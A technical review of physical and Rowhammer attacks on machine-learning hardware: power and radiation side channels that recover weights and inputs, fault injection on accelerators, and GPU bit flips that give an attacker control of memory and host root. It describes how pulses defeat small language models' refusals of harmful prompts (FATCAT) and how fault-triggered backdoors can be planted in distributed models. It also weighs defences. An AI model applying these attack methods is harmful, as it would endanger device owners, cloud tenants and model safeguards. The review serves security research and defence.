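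*BarraCUDA* suggests starting each sum from the filter's bias instead of zero, which should add almost no overhead. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which in FP16 raises the number of combinations to as many as 4.3 billion. Once the attacker has found that pair, however, the remaining weights are as easy to guess as before. The defence also doesn't work for the INT8 software that Horvath and colleagues tested, because its biases are in a different number format.

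*No TPU Left Behind* offers a defence for chips already on the market. Kurian and colleagues train several versions of each layer's weights and choose one at random for every run. During training, they combine the versions at random so that any version of one layer works with any version of the next, and they train the versions to differ from each other. The Edge TPU can't choose between sets of weights with an if-statement, so the software multiplies the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds up the results. For convolutional layers, it has to run every version in random order and keep only one output.

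With $V$ versions, the chip uses a particular set of weights at a given moment in only one run out of $V$. The correlation falls to about $1/V$ of its original value, so the attacker needs about $V^2$ times as many traces. Kurian and colleagues likewise found that protection grows with the square of the number of versions, while the model's size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions. With four versions, the ten days of measurement in *BarraCUDA* would become about 160 days.

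In its strongest setting, the defence brought the leakage test score below the 4.5 threshold for most of a network and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Some layers still leaked, and an attacker could start with those. Passing the test also does not guarantee safety, because it examines one moment at a time. In convolutional layers every version still runs each time, so an attacker could add up measurements from several moments, as they could against shuffling.

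The defence does not hide the architecture, which Kurian and colleagues assume the attacker already knows. In *TPUXtract*, they suggest randomly inserting dummy operations between layers so that the victim's trace no longer lines up with the attacker's recordings of candidate layers. They did not test how well this works or how much it would slow the chip.

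## Can a user's input be recovered from power readings?

A user's photograph or prompt may pass through the chip only once, leaving an attacker with a single noisy power trace. A model's weights stay the same between runs, so an attacker trying to recover them can record many traces and average out the noise.

A partly recovered input can be enough for an attacker. A digit with some wrong pixels is still readable, and a single word in a medical question can reveal a diagnosis. The attacker can also do most of the measuring beforehand by running chosen inputs on a similar device and learning how each one affects the power readings.

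### Digits from a convolution unit

In *I Know What You See* (2018), Wei, Luo and colleagues rebuilt images of handwritten digits from the power consumption of an FPGA running a neural network. They used a board designed for such measurements and recorded the voltage across a resistor on its supply line. They targeted the network's first layer because it processes the image itself. The attacker had to know the image size and the layer's shape, but not the weights.

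The accelerator used a line buffer, a common circuit for convolutions that stores the last few rows of the image. In each clock cycle, one new pixel enters the buffer and the others move along by one place. With a 3 × 3 filter, the circuit then multiplies a window of nine neighbouring pixels by nine weights and adds the results. The power drawn in one cycle therefore depends on only 12 pixels: the nine in the window and the three that have just left it.

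When the window slides across a plain background, the new pixels match the old ones, so few wires switch and the circuit draws little power. The attacker marks these cycles as background, which leaves a silhouette of the digit.

Recovering a digit's silhouette required only one power trace of one filter. Wei and colleagues tested 500 digits, and a classifier that recognises 99.2% of ordinary digit images recognised 81.6% of the silhouettes. With a 5 × 5 filter, accuracy fell to 64.6%. A cycle looks like background only if the whole window is background, so larger windows make the strokes look thicker and many digits start to resemble an 8.

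An attacker who could first run known images on the same accelerator did better. Wei and colleagues recorded the power drawn for 300 known digits and built a table linking power to pixel values. The network applies many filters to the same image, so one run gives several measurements of each pixel. Using nine filters, they looked up possible values for each group of 12 pixels and chose values that agreed where the groups overlapped. The classifier recognised 89.8% of the rebuilt digits. When the researchers averaged the possible values instead, it recognised only 15%, although the pixels were still close to the originals on average.

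White digits on a black background are easy to recover. Wei and colleagues also tested the attack on a mammogram and recovered the outline of the breast, enough for an attacker to identify the type of scan. They note that the attack relies on the line buffer and does not directly apply to GPUs or TPUs.

### Sensors inside a shared FPGA

Wei and colleagues needed physical access to the board, but a co-tenant on an FPGA could measure voltage from inside the chip. All the circuits on an FPGA draw current from the same power network. When one draws more, the voltage around it drops slightly and nearby logic slows down. The co-tenant can build a circuit that measures this delay.

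One such sensor is a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters. Its output keeps flipping, and the attacker counts the flips. A lower count means a lower voltage, but an accurate count takes too long to catch changes within a single clock cycle. A faster sensor, the delay line, sends a signal along a chain of logic elements and records how far the signal gets in one cycle.

In *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020), Moini, Tian and colleagues built a 256-element delay line next to a binarised network that recognised handwritten digits. They averaged the readings from many runs of the same image and used a threshold to separate the digit from its background. The table gives the correlation between one original digit and its reconstruction, where 1 is a perfect match.

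| FPGA | Runs of the same image | Sensor beside the victim | Sensor farther away on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 board | 3,000 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| VCU118 board | 3,000 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| AWS F1 cloud machine | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

On the ZCU104, the digit was recognisable after about 200 runs, still far more than a user who uploads a photograph once would provide. Moini and colleagues suggest that a surveillance camera might send the same image repeatedly. Real frames differ slightly, so the researchers also averaged 6,000 versions of the digit with small random pixel changes, and could still recognise it.

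The attack depended heavily on black backgrounds. Changing the background pixels from 0 to 1, a difference invisible to the eye, reduced the correlation on the ZCU104 from 0.82 to 0.62. With pictures of clothing, the attack recovered outlines but not textures.

In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) used a delay line to reconstruct 224 × 224 pixel colour photographs on a small PYNQ-Z2 board. If the victim's circuit processes red, green and blue separately, the attacker can measure each colour. If it processes them together, the attacker gets a grey image and uses another model to guess the colours. Etim and colleagues point out that some of the detail in the final pictures comes from this model, not the victim.

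The researchers also made the attack easier by targeting a single filter from one layer, slowing it down, and amplifying its effect on the power supply. They had to run the same photograph through the filter more than once, because the sensor could record only half an image at a time.

The colour reconstructions also assume that power rises with a pixel's brightness, which Etim and colleagues call a best case. Power depends more closely on the number of ones in the pixel's binary value. For example, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so processing two nearly identical shades can use very different amounts of power. The researchers therefore trained classifiers on photographs in which they had replaced each pixel with its number of ones. The best classifier chose the correct category out of 1,000 for 74.2% of 50,000 images. But software had calculated the number of ones exactly, so this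 figure is closer to an upper limit on the attack's accuracy than a measurement of it. The hardware test used only nine photographs.

Neither attack recovered weights. Etim and colleagues cite work that used side channels to recover the data flow and scheduling of encrypted accelerator designs. Correlation analysis could in principle also extract weights from sensor readings, but it requires known inputs, which a co-tenant would have only if the victim offered a service it could use.

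Amazon gave each F1 FPGA to one AWS customer at a time, so Moini and colleagues tested their attack on a chip they rented, placing both the target circuit and the circuit spying on it themselves. Etim and colleagues report that Amazon's newer F2 machines have the same restriction. They say that researchers are developing ways for customers to share an FPGA and that cloud companies are exploring the idea. A more immediate risk is that a circuit design bought from another company could contain a hidden sensor.

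### Power counters that software can read

Many chips report their power use and clock frequency to software so that operators can manage heat and electricity. An attacker can use these readings without a probe or a custom circuit. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* cites PLATYPUS (2021), a software-based power attack on x86 processors. NVIDIA's driver also reports both readings for its GPUs. An attacker can infer power demand from frequency, because a chip at its power limit slows down when its work demands more current.

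These counters are much slower than a delay line. Wei and colleagues' accelerator took about 70 microseconds to process one image with one of its circuits, so a counter that updated every millisecond would average over about 14 runs. An attacker can compensate by repeating the same computation many times when the secret is fixed, as with an encryption key, but not when a prompt runs only once. Slow counters are therefore more likely to reveal when a model is working, and for how long, than the words it is processing.

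### Words from a language model

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recovered words from a current language model, Llama 3.2 1B, by measuring radiation. They ran the model on the ordinary processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and placed a probe under the board. They targeted the model's final layer, whose input $h$ the LeftoverLocals attack read from memory.

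The researchers collected about 2,400 traces for each of 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". They converted the traces into images that show how the signal's frequencies change over time, and trained an image classifier on most of them. The classifier identified the word from a single new trace 97.2% of the time, and 89.0% of the time when trained on only 250 traces per word. An attacker can therefore collect the repeated traces in advance and needs only one from the victim.

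To recover other words, Alhalawani and colleagues trained another model to estimate $h$ from the trace and multiplied the estimate by the public matrix $W$, as in LeftoverLocals. For the 50 training words, the method picked the right token out of 128,256 in 94.3% of cases. They then adjusted it to work better on new words and tested it on 25 of them. The correct token was among the top 100 candidates in 67% of cases but almost never in the top five. The candidates still often suggest the subject. For "clinic", an earlier version of the method returned "doctor" and "patient".

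Since $h$ also depends on the earlier text, the researchers trained a third model to reconstruct the prompt from $h$. They needed no further measurements because they could run millions of prompts through the public model and record $h$ directly. In 1,024 tests, the reconstructed prompt contained the right keyword 88.7% of the time.

However, every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword, so the model was generating the keyword when the researchers took their measurements. The result is good evidence that radiation can reveal an output word, but much weaker evidence that it can reveal an ordinary prompt, because the answer may not repeat the sensitive part.

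The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used a trigger signal to find the right part of each trace. They argue that a real attacker could find it by matching patterns and could handle speed changes with better equipment. They left GPUs to future work. For other kinds of network, they cite ScaAR (2025), an attack that extracts users' inputs from small devices through radiation.

### Large models and batches

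These results probably carry over poorly to a busy GPU server. In Wei and colleagues' circuit, 12 pixels determined the power drawn in each cycle, while a GPU processes thousands of values at once. Servers also combine prompts from many users into batches. If 32 prompts contribute equally and independently to the signal, the correlation with any one of them could fall to less than a fifth of what it would be if that prompt were processed alone. By the formula in the previous section, the attacker would need up to 32 times as many traces. Repeating the measurement is also difficult, because the other prompts in the batch keep changing.

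Coarser information, such as the length of an answer, is easier to recover. Horvath and colleagues detected one burst per token from an RTX 4090, so with a single user, counting the bursts would give the answer's length. In a batch, each burst covers a token for every active user, so the count is less informative about any one of them.

The risk is greater for devices that serve one person at a time, such as a medical scanner or a home assistant. They run smaller models, usually without batching inputs, and an attacker may be able to buy an identical device to practise on.

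### Restricting sensors and separating tenants

Operators can stop ordinary programs from reading power counters. Linux now reserves Intel's energy counters for administrators, and a GPU operator can withhold power readings from customers' containers. These restrictions do not stop the operator, or someone with a probe, from measuring power.

FPGA clouds can inspect customers' circuits before loading them. Ring oscillators are fairly easy to find because ordinary designs rarely contain such loops. Delay lines are harder to ban because they use the same fast elements that FPGAs use for addition. Moini and colleagues ran a delay line on AWS, so Amazon's checks in 2020 evidently did not block it.

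Keeping tenants apart on the same chip only partly protects them. The AWS FPGA has three pieces of silicon in one package, and the digit still leaked when the sensor and the victim were on different pieces. Giving each customer a whole FPGA is safer, although Moini and colleagues cite a covert channel between separate FPGAs that share a power supply.

Where tenants share a chip, Moini and colleagues suggest surrounding the victim's circuit with others that switch constantly and drown out its signal. They also suggest processing each image's pixels in a different random order, so that the attacker can't tell which pixel each reading belongs to. They tested neither idea. Wei and colleagues propose masking, or running the filters in random order, but random ordering works only against attackers who combine several filters.

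Changing the input in a fixed way is a less promising defence. Etim and colleagues replaced each pixel value with a similar one that had a different number of 1 bits. This reduced the victim's accuracy more than the attacker's, and an attacker who retrained on the altered images regained some accuracy. They conclude that a robust defence would have to change the pixels randomly or differently for each image.

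## What do voltage, clock and laser faults do to a neural network?

An FPGA tenant who can measure a neighbour's supply voltage can also lower it by drawing a lot of current at once. If the voltage drops far enough, the neighbour's circuits produce wrong numbers. Other attackers cause similar faults by changing a GPU's voltage and clock settings in software, or by aiming a laser or an electromagnetic pulse at a chip.

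### Missing the clock edge

A chip's clock divides its work into cycles. At the start of a cycle, registers pass their values to a block of logic, such as a multiplier, and at the next clock edge another register stores the result. The result is reliable only if

$$t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}} \le T,$$

where $t_{\text{logic}}$ is the time the signals take to get through the logic, $t_{\text{setup}}$ is the short time for which the result must be steady before the edge, and $T$ is the length of the cycle. A drop in voltage slows the logic, which lengthens $t_{\text{logic}}$. A clock glitch makes an edge arrive early, which shortens $T$. At 500 MHz, for example, a cycle lasts 2 nanoseconds. If a multiplier and its register need 1.8 nanoseconds, a voltage drop that slows them by 15% raises this to 2.07, and the register stores the result before it is ready.

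The stored value may be the previous result or a mixture of old and new bits. A glitch can also make a processor skip an instruction or bypass a security check, according to *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026).

These errors are transient. Once the voltage recovers, the next multiplication is correct, and the weights in memory have not changed. A flipped bit in memory, by contrast, affects every input until something overwrites it. But a brief disturbance can cause a lasting error if it corrupts a value on its way into memory.

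Lasers and electromagnetic pulses disturb a small part of the chip. Laser light frees electric charge in the transistors it hits, which can briefly switch them. To create an electromagnetic pulse, the attacker discharges current through a small coil just above the chip, and the changing magnetic field induces currents in the wiring. These currents can flip bits in registers or delay signals past the clock edge. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) write in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* that researchers do not fully understand the process on any commercial chip.

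### Skipped instructions

Breier, Hou and colleagues believe their paper *DeepLaser* (2018) reported the first physical fault attack on a deep neural network. They opened the package of the 8-bit microcontroller on an Arduino Uno hobby board and focused a laser on a spot of 15 by 3.5 micrometres. Only about 0.04% of the chip's area was sensitive, but a hit there could make the processor skip a single instruction.

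The experiments targeted activation functions. For a positive input, the code for ReLU jumps over the lines that set the output to zero, so a fault that skips the jump makes the output always zero. The sigmoid function is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and skipping the minus sign gives $1/(1+e^{x})$, which is one minus the right answer. The same fault reverses the sign of tanh. Faults in softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, produced only invalid output or no output.

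Breier and colleagues did this on a tiny network with random weights, and only simulated the attack on trained networks. To make a network misclassify more than half of its inputs, the attacker had to fault at least half of the neurons in the last hidden layer with sigmoid or tanh, and three-quarters with ReLU. That would take many precisely timed laser shots. The chip also signalled when each targeted operation began, which a device under real attack would not do.

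Later attackers had more success targeting the end of the network, where a single fault can determine the output. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) describes a 2022 attack in which Fukuda and colleagues used a clock glitch to end the softmax loop after its first step. The scores of all the other classes stayed at zero, so the microcontroller assigned every input to the first class.

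In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) used a single clock glitch on an FPGA to disrupt argmax, the step that picks the class with the highest score. They call this the first targeted misclassification of a convolutional network on an FPGA. But Hommes and colleagues point out that the attacker could make the circuit skip a chosen class but couldn't control which class it reported instead.

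Hommes and colleagues let the attacker choose the model's answer by combining a fault with a backdoor. The attacker first trains the model to give a chosen answer when a particular pattern appears in its intermediate values, then distributes it, for example through a public model library. The model works normally until an electromagnetic pulse or voltage glitch creates the pattern. The input never contains a trigger, so defences that search inputs for one can't detect the attack. They demonstrated this on a 32-bit microcontroller with small image classifiers. The attacker has to tamper with the model and later get close to the device, which limits the attack to fairly determined adversaries.

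### Random faults and chosen ones

Many random faults don't change a network's output because each value usually has little influence on it. A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so one wrong product may barely change the sum. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which removes any error in a sum that stays negative. A classifier's answer changes only if a different class ends up with the highest score. Storing numbers as INT8 also limits the size of an error.

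*Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares random and targeted faults on GPUs. The attacker is a malicious host operator who cannot read the customer's memory but controls the GPU's driver, which can change the voltage and frequency. GPUs normally adjust both to save power. Researchers had already used such controls to attack protected software on Intel and Arm processors.

Qiu and colleagues calculated how much a flipped bit in each intermediate value would increase the network's error, and chose the ten most sensitive values. They then timed the network to find when the GPU calculated those values, and used a search algorithm to tune the faults. Lowering the voltage and raising the frequency together worked best, since either change alone usually crashed the GPU or left it unresponsive. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost on a GeForce GTX 1650.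 The targeted faults here did not depend on the input.

| Network and data | Accuracy without faults | Lost to random faults | Lost to targeted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 98.2% | 4.2 | 71.9 |
| AlexNet, digits | 98.7% | 1.9 | 64.7 |
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 97.6% | 3.5 | 61.6 |
| MobileNet, faces | 98.8% | 6.8 | 63.0 |

The average accuracy loss across three consumer GPUs was 64.5 points, including results from a version of the attack that chose its targets for each input. Attempts to make LeNet-5 mistake one digit for another specific digit succeeded 67.9% of the time.

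The difference between the columns is large enough to show that the choice of faults matters, although Qiu and colleagues don't say whether both tests used the same number of faults. The attack may not have hit the ten chosen values individually, because the search adjusted the timing in steps of a millisecond, and a GPU can perform billions of operations in that time. Qiu and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no access to the model's weights or structure, but calculating the sensitive values requires a copy of the model. The customer's side ran in containers on a Windows PC, and the researchers did not test data-centre GPUs or NVIDIA's confidential mode, which came later.

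### Lowering a neighbour's voltage on a shared FPGA

*DeepStrike* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2021) requires much less knowledge of the victim. It put two tenants' circuits on one small FPGA board. The victim ran LeNet-5 with 8-bit numbers. The attacker had a delay-line sensor, like those in the previous section, and power-wasting circuits that took up about 15% of the chip's logic slices.

Different types of layer produce different voltage patterns. The attacker records these patterns while the victim processes ordinary inputs, and uses them to choose which layer to attack. When the sensor detects the start of the next run, the attacker's circuit waits for that layer and then switches on the power-wasting circuits in 10-nanosecond bursts.

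Faults in the second convolutional layer did the most damage. After 4,500 bursts, digit-recognition accuracy fell by 14 points, from 96.17% to about 82%. Bursts at random moments did much less damage. Even the timed faults had a much smaller effect than Lightning's, probably because the attacker could choose a layer but not the most sensitive values within it.

Luo and colleagues tested the FPGA's multipliers separately to find out why convolutional layers were vulnerable. Designers often run these multipliers at twice the speed of the surrounding logic, which leaves little spare time in each cycle. Some faulty multipliers returned the previous result and delivered the correct one a cycle later. A fully connected layer can often tolerate the delay, because the late product still enters its long sum. Other faults gave random results, which affect convolutional layers more because they perform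 more multiplications. A layer that takes longer to run also gives the attacker time for more bursts.

The attack needs two customers on one FPGA at the same time. Luo and colleagues built their own prototype of such a service and did not test a commercial cloud.

### Pulses on current edge devices

An electromagnetic pulse can severely reduce a model's accuracy even when it is imprecisely timed. In recent experiments, Kučerák and colleagues fired single pulses at Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, an older USB accelerator, while it ran three image classifiers. They could control the timing only to within milliseconds, so they could not choose which layer to disrupt. At a sensitive spot on the chip, between 18% and 31% of pulses reduced accuracy from over 70% to below 5%. After these pulses, the device reported no error and kept giving wrong answers until someone reloaded the model. Another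 12% to 40% of pulses made the device hang.

Pulses did this even when the device was idle with a model loaded, so the fault must have changed stored data, such as weights, instructions or settings, that every later calculation used. Networks can tolerate a wrong multiplication result far more easily than a wrong setting.

*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on two newer NVIDIA boards for robots and other devices, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Jetson AGX Thor. The attacker removes the heat sink and holds a coil near the connection between the chip and its memory. A second probe picks up the GPU's electromagnetic radiation and triggers a pulse from the coil. Both boards encrypt their memory but don't check whether the encrypted data has changed, so when the chip decrypts a faulty block, at least 16 bytes become random values. In floating-point formats, some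 of these values are likely to be huge.

Researchers tested whether faults could stop two small language models from refusing harmful requests. On the Orin Nano, 97 of 100 harmful prompts to Llama 3.2 1B produced an unsafe answer in at least one of 50 attempts. With 15 attempts, 40 prompts did. On the Thor, 50 attempts gave 34 unsafe answers for Llama and 40 for Gemma 3 1B. In most cases the fault affected only the current answer, but a pulse while the model was loading could reduce refusals until someone reloaded it.

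Both models are publicly available, so the researchers could study copies to find sensitive places. An attacker targeting a private model would have to find them by trial and error on the device, which the researchers did not test. Anyone can remove the refusals from a public model without special equipment, so the attack matters more for private models inside locked products, or for models that control machines.

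Horvath and colleagues tested the second case with a robot arm whose model turned camera images into motor commands. Pulses during operation rarely caused large movements, and the arm recovered within about two seconds. Pulses during start-up were more dangerous. Of 163 attempts, 17% corrupted the model, and a third of the corrupted models made the arm's planned movements erratic until a restart. More than half produced invalid numbers instead. The robot's original software would have stopped at these, but the researchers changed it to discard the invalid plan and continue.

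NVIDIA acknowledged their report in October 2026. None of the experiments in this section attacked a data-centre GPU, which is harder to reach and spreads its work across many more circuits.

### Using faults to extract weights

An attacker can also learn a weight by comparing a model's normal output with a faulty one. *SNIFF* (2020) considers a network that combines a public feature extractor with a new private layer. The attacker can calculate the private layer's inputs with the public part. Suppose the score for class $a$ is a sum that includes $w_ix_i$, and a fault reverses the sign of that product. The score changes by $-2w_ix_i$. If $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities the model reports for two classes, the attacker can see this change in their ratio:

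$$\Delta \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = -2w_ix_i.$$

Since $x_i$ is known, this gives $w_i$.

If a laser fault can only set a bit to 1 and has no effect on the output, the bit was probably 1 already. Hommes and colleagues list a 2024 attack by Hector and colleagues that used laser faults to extract weights from a 32-bit microcontroller, and a 2026 attack by Mun and colleagues that recovered output-layer weights with electromagnetic pulses. *BarkBeetle* (2025) attacks decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, by using voltage glitches to force the program down a chosen branch.

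These methods scale badly. A model with one billion INT8 weights has eight billion bits. At ten successful faults per second and one bit per fault, reading them all would take about 25 years.

### Sensors, locks and repeated work

Locking the voltage controls would prevent attacks like Lightning. Even if each setting is limited to a safe range, a permitted high frequency can be too fast for a permitted low voltage, so Qiu and colleagues propose that the GPU accept only tested pairs of settings. The hardware has to enforce this, since a malicious operator could alter a check in the driver. The lock would not stop an attacker who induces faults with a coil or a laser.

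Voltage and electromagnetic sensors can detect physical attacks too. Horvath and colleagues suggest that the chip erase its data or reset itself when a sensor detects a pulse. The threshold is hard to set because a chip's normal operation also makes its voltage fluctuate. An attacker who only wants to stop the device could trigger the sensor on purpose.

FPGA clouds can reject circuits that look designed to waste power. DeepStrike's circuits passed the standard design check because Luo and colleagues had added storage elements to the loops that the check looks for. Stricter screening could catch that design, but an attacker can also hide the power-wasting logic in what looks like an ordinary neural network. Giving each customer a whole chip is safer, as it is with voltage sensors.

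Repeating a calculation and comparing the results catches most transient faults, but doing this for the whole network doubles the computation. Repeating only argmax would add almost no computation and should catch a single glitch like the one in *Precision Strike*, but it would miss errors in earlier layers. Repeating the whole network does not help if both runs read the same corrupted weights.

To detect lasting faults, Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly testing the device on an image with a known answer. A few such images would almost certainly reveal a model whose accuracy had fallen below 5%. Subtler damage is easier to miss. In one of the *FATCAT* experiments, a corrupted Gemma model refused only about half as many harmful prompts as before, but its score on a general knowledge test did not change. To detect that kind of fault, an operator has to include harmful requests in the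 tests.

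## How are bits flipped in graphics memory?

Most of the faults in the last section required a coil, a laser or control over a chip's voltage, but Rowhammer requires only a program that reads memory rapidly in a carefully chosen order.

Each time a memory chip opens a row, the cells in the rows beside it lose a little extra charge. If a program opens one row often enough before the next refresh, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to flip its bit. The number of openings this takes is called the Rowhammer threshold, and it has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites thresholds of about 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4.

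Researchers first reported Rowhammer publicly in 2014 and for the next decade studied it almost entirely on memory attached to CPUs. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits on a separate graphics card, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, in *GPUHammer*. The lowest threshold they measured for a bit flip was about 12,300 row activations.

### Three obstacles on a GPU

To flip bits, an attacker has to alternate reads between rows in the same bank, a section of a memory chip that can have only one row open at a time. Each read then forces the chip to close one row and open another, which disturbs the neighbouring rows. Reading the same row repeatedly does not disturb its neighbours, because the row stays open. The attacker therefore has to know which addresses share a bank, but NVIDIA's GPUs do not reveal where a program's data is in physical memory, even to administrators.

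Lin and colleagues used timing to work out which addresses are in different rows of the same bank, because reading two such addresses takes slightly longer. The difference was hard to see at first because some memory chips are farther from the compute units than others, so a single read took anywhere from 280 to 370 nanoseconds. It became clear once the researchers compared only addresses with similar delays. Mapping a bank took about four hours. The map remained valid after a restart because a program that requests nearly all the GPU's memory gets the same physical layout each time.

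Speed is the next obstacle. GPUs are built to move large amounts of data rather than to answer single requests quickly, so one read takes about 300 nanoseconds, roughly four times as long as on an ordinary processor. The attacker also has less time, because the A6000 refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, sooner than the GDDR6 standard requires. In that time, a program that waits for each read to finish can open about 77,000 rows, while the memory can open about 510,000, or one every 45 nanoseconds. The researchers got much closer to this limit by running many threads at once.

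The memory chips also have a defence, Target Row Refresh (TRR), which detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Manufacturers keep its design secret. On the A6000, bits flipped only when the program cycled through at least 17 rows, which suggests TRR can track 16 rows in each bank. The attacker therefore reads extra rows as decoys to fill the tracker. The reads must also be synchronised with the chip's refresh commands, so that TRR misses the same row every time.

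Decoys use up most of the available reads. With 24 rows in rotation, the A6000 could perform about 393,000 row openings between refreshes, or 16,384 per row. That is only a third more than the lowest threshold. A single thread would have opened each row only about 3,200 times.

This narrow margin helps explain why the attack flipped so few bits. Lin and colleagues found eight flips on an A6000 after about 30 hours on each of four banks, with error correction (ECC) switched off. They found none on an A100, which has HBM, or on a laptop version of the RTX 3080, which has GDDR6. Hu and colleagues replicated the A6000 result, finding 11 flips when they ran the same code on their own card.

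Even eight flips are useful to an attacker, because the same cells tend to flip again. The attacker can search for weak cells in advance, then arrange for a victim's data to land on one. In *GPUHammer*, the attacking program released the memory containing a weak cell just before the victim's program requested memory, and a widely used memory manager immediately gave the released memory to the victim. A single flip then ruined an image classifier's accuracy.

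### Hammering from both sides

A row loses charge faster if the attacker hammers the rows on both sides of it. This is difficult in GDDR6 because the physical order of the rows does not match their numbering. Hu and colleagues found the true neighbours of known weak cells by testing nearby rows one at a time. Hammering both neighbours lowered the threshold for these cells from about 13,000 to 8,500.

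At first, though, this method flipped fewer bits, probably because TRR had two heavily used rows to detect instead of one. The researchers then found that TRR sampled reads during only part of the interval between refresh commands, so they timed the important reads to fall outside that part. They also attacked six banks in parallel.

Sixteen of the 17 A6000 cards tested had flips, with an average of 1,032 per gigabyte of memory. The rate ranged from 233 flips per gigabyte on one card to 4,051 on another, so testing a single card is a poor guide to how vulnerable a GPU model is. The GPUHammer method averaged 44 flips per gigabyte on the same cards. Hu and colleagues found no flips on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, which are from the next generation.

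Another attack from 2026, GeForge (by Wan, Guo and colleagues), read the important row several times in each cycle to disturb its neighbours more. According to *GPUThor*, by Lin and colleagues, it still produced only 2.2 flips per bank on an A6000, about the same as GPUHammer. Accounts of GeForge also report 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card that is not in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

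### How one flip breaks isolation

GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach all used bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which keep programs out of each other's memory. Each page table entry contains the number of a physical page. Suppose one of the attacker's entries points to page 1,000, and Rowhammer flips the bit worth 16. The entry now points to page 1,016, and the GPU follows it as usual.

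If page 1,016 belongs to another program, the attacker can read and change that one page. If it instead contains another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and write any page number into it, which gives access to all of the GPU's memory.

The attacker has to get page tables into the right places, because the driver normally stores them away from programs' data. In all three attacks, the attacker creates so many page-table entries that the driver runs out of its usual space and puts new tables among the attacker's data. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues used a delay to tell when this happened. The GPU's memory was almost full, so the driver had to move some data to the host to make room for a new table.

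Most flips are no use for this, because a flip has to hit particular bits of an entry. Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of theirs. *GPUBreach* reports 34 flips in six banks, of which nine were usable, and each usable flip took about three hours to find. Once one was found, taking over the GPU's memory took less than 20 seconds.

The attack stole a language model's weights and also secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library. The keys stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack recovered 44 out of 1,000. Weights are an easier target because they stay in memory for as long as the model runs.

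### From the GPU to the host

A page-table entry also records whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. An attacker who can edit page tables can therefore make the GPU read and write host memory. The GPU can reach all of host memory if the IOMMU is off, but only the areas the driver has opened to it if the IOMMU is on.

Hu and colleagues report gaining access to all host memory in an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, not counting the earlier search for flips. Their description of the test machine does not mention the IOMMU, but Lin and colleagues write in *GPUThor* that it was switched off for both GDDRHammer and GeForge. They are very likely right about GDDRHammer, because an active IOMMU would have blocked direct access to most of the host's memory. The attack is still realistic, since the IOMMU is often off by default on Ubuntu, a common version of Linux.

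GPUBreach gained root (full administrator) access despite the IOMMU by attacking the NVIDIA driver, which runs on the host with high privileges. The driver shares some host memory with the GPU so that the GPU's management processor can send it messages, and the IOMMU has to allow the GPU to write there. The driver is written as if only trusted parts of the GPU will write to this memory, and it does not properly check the messages.

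One value in a message sets how much data the driver copies. If the attacker makes it too large, the driver copies more data than its buffer can hold and overwrites neighbouring data, including an address that the driver later writes to. By choosing this address, the attacker can make the driver change memory that the GPU cannot reach, such as the record of a program's privileges. The IOMMU works correctly, but it cannot stop the driver from acting on a false message.

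The attack assumes that the attacker has already learned some of the operating system's memory addresses through another side channel. The driver's weakness does not depend on the GPU model. Lin and colleagues reproduced the attack on the host by simulating flips on two other GPUs, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, although they had not found real flips on either.

### Why earlier attacks flipped so few bits

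*GPUThor*, published in September 2026, identifies two reasons why earlier attacks were relatively weak. One is that GPUs combine memory requests to save bandwidth. If a program requests the same row several times in quick succession, the memory controller may open the row only once. Lin and colleagues detected this from timing. Nine reads took 484 nanoseconds when each went to a different row, but only 469 when some went to the same row, so the chip must have opened fewer rows.

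They think GeForge flipped so few bits because it read the same row repeatedly in a way that would let the GPU combine the reads. This is a reasonable inference from GeForge's design and results, but they do not report running GeForge's code. They also found a way to issue repeated reads that the GPU keeps separate.

The other reason is the timing of TRR. Lin and colleagues tested read sequences of different lengths and found that most of those that worked fitted evenly into 72 refresh intervals. They concluded that TRR acts about once every 72 intervals, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that it could act at every refresh command. An attacker can therefore use a longer sequence, with more reads of the important row and enough decoys to hide it.

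Together, these changes let the attacker open one row up to 110,000 times between refreshes, nearly nine times the threshold. GPUHammer reached about 16,000, just above the threshold. The table shows the results on four NVIDIA Ampere cards with ECC off. The researchers attacked four banks on each card, each for 24 hours.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor's flips per GB | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
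|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | about 72,800 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | about 75,000 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | about 377,600 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | about 114,500 | 53 | 0 |

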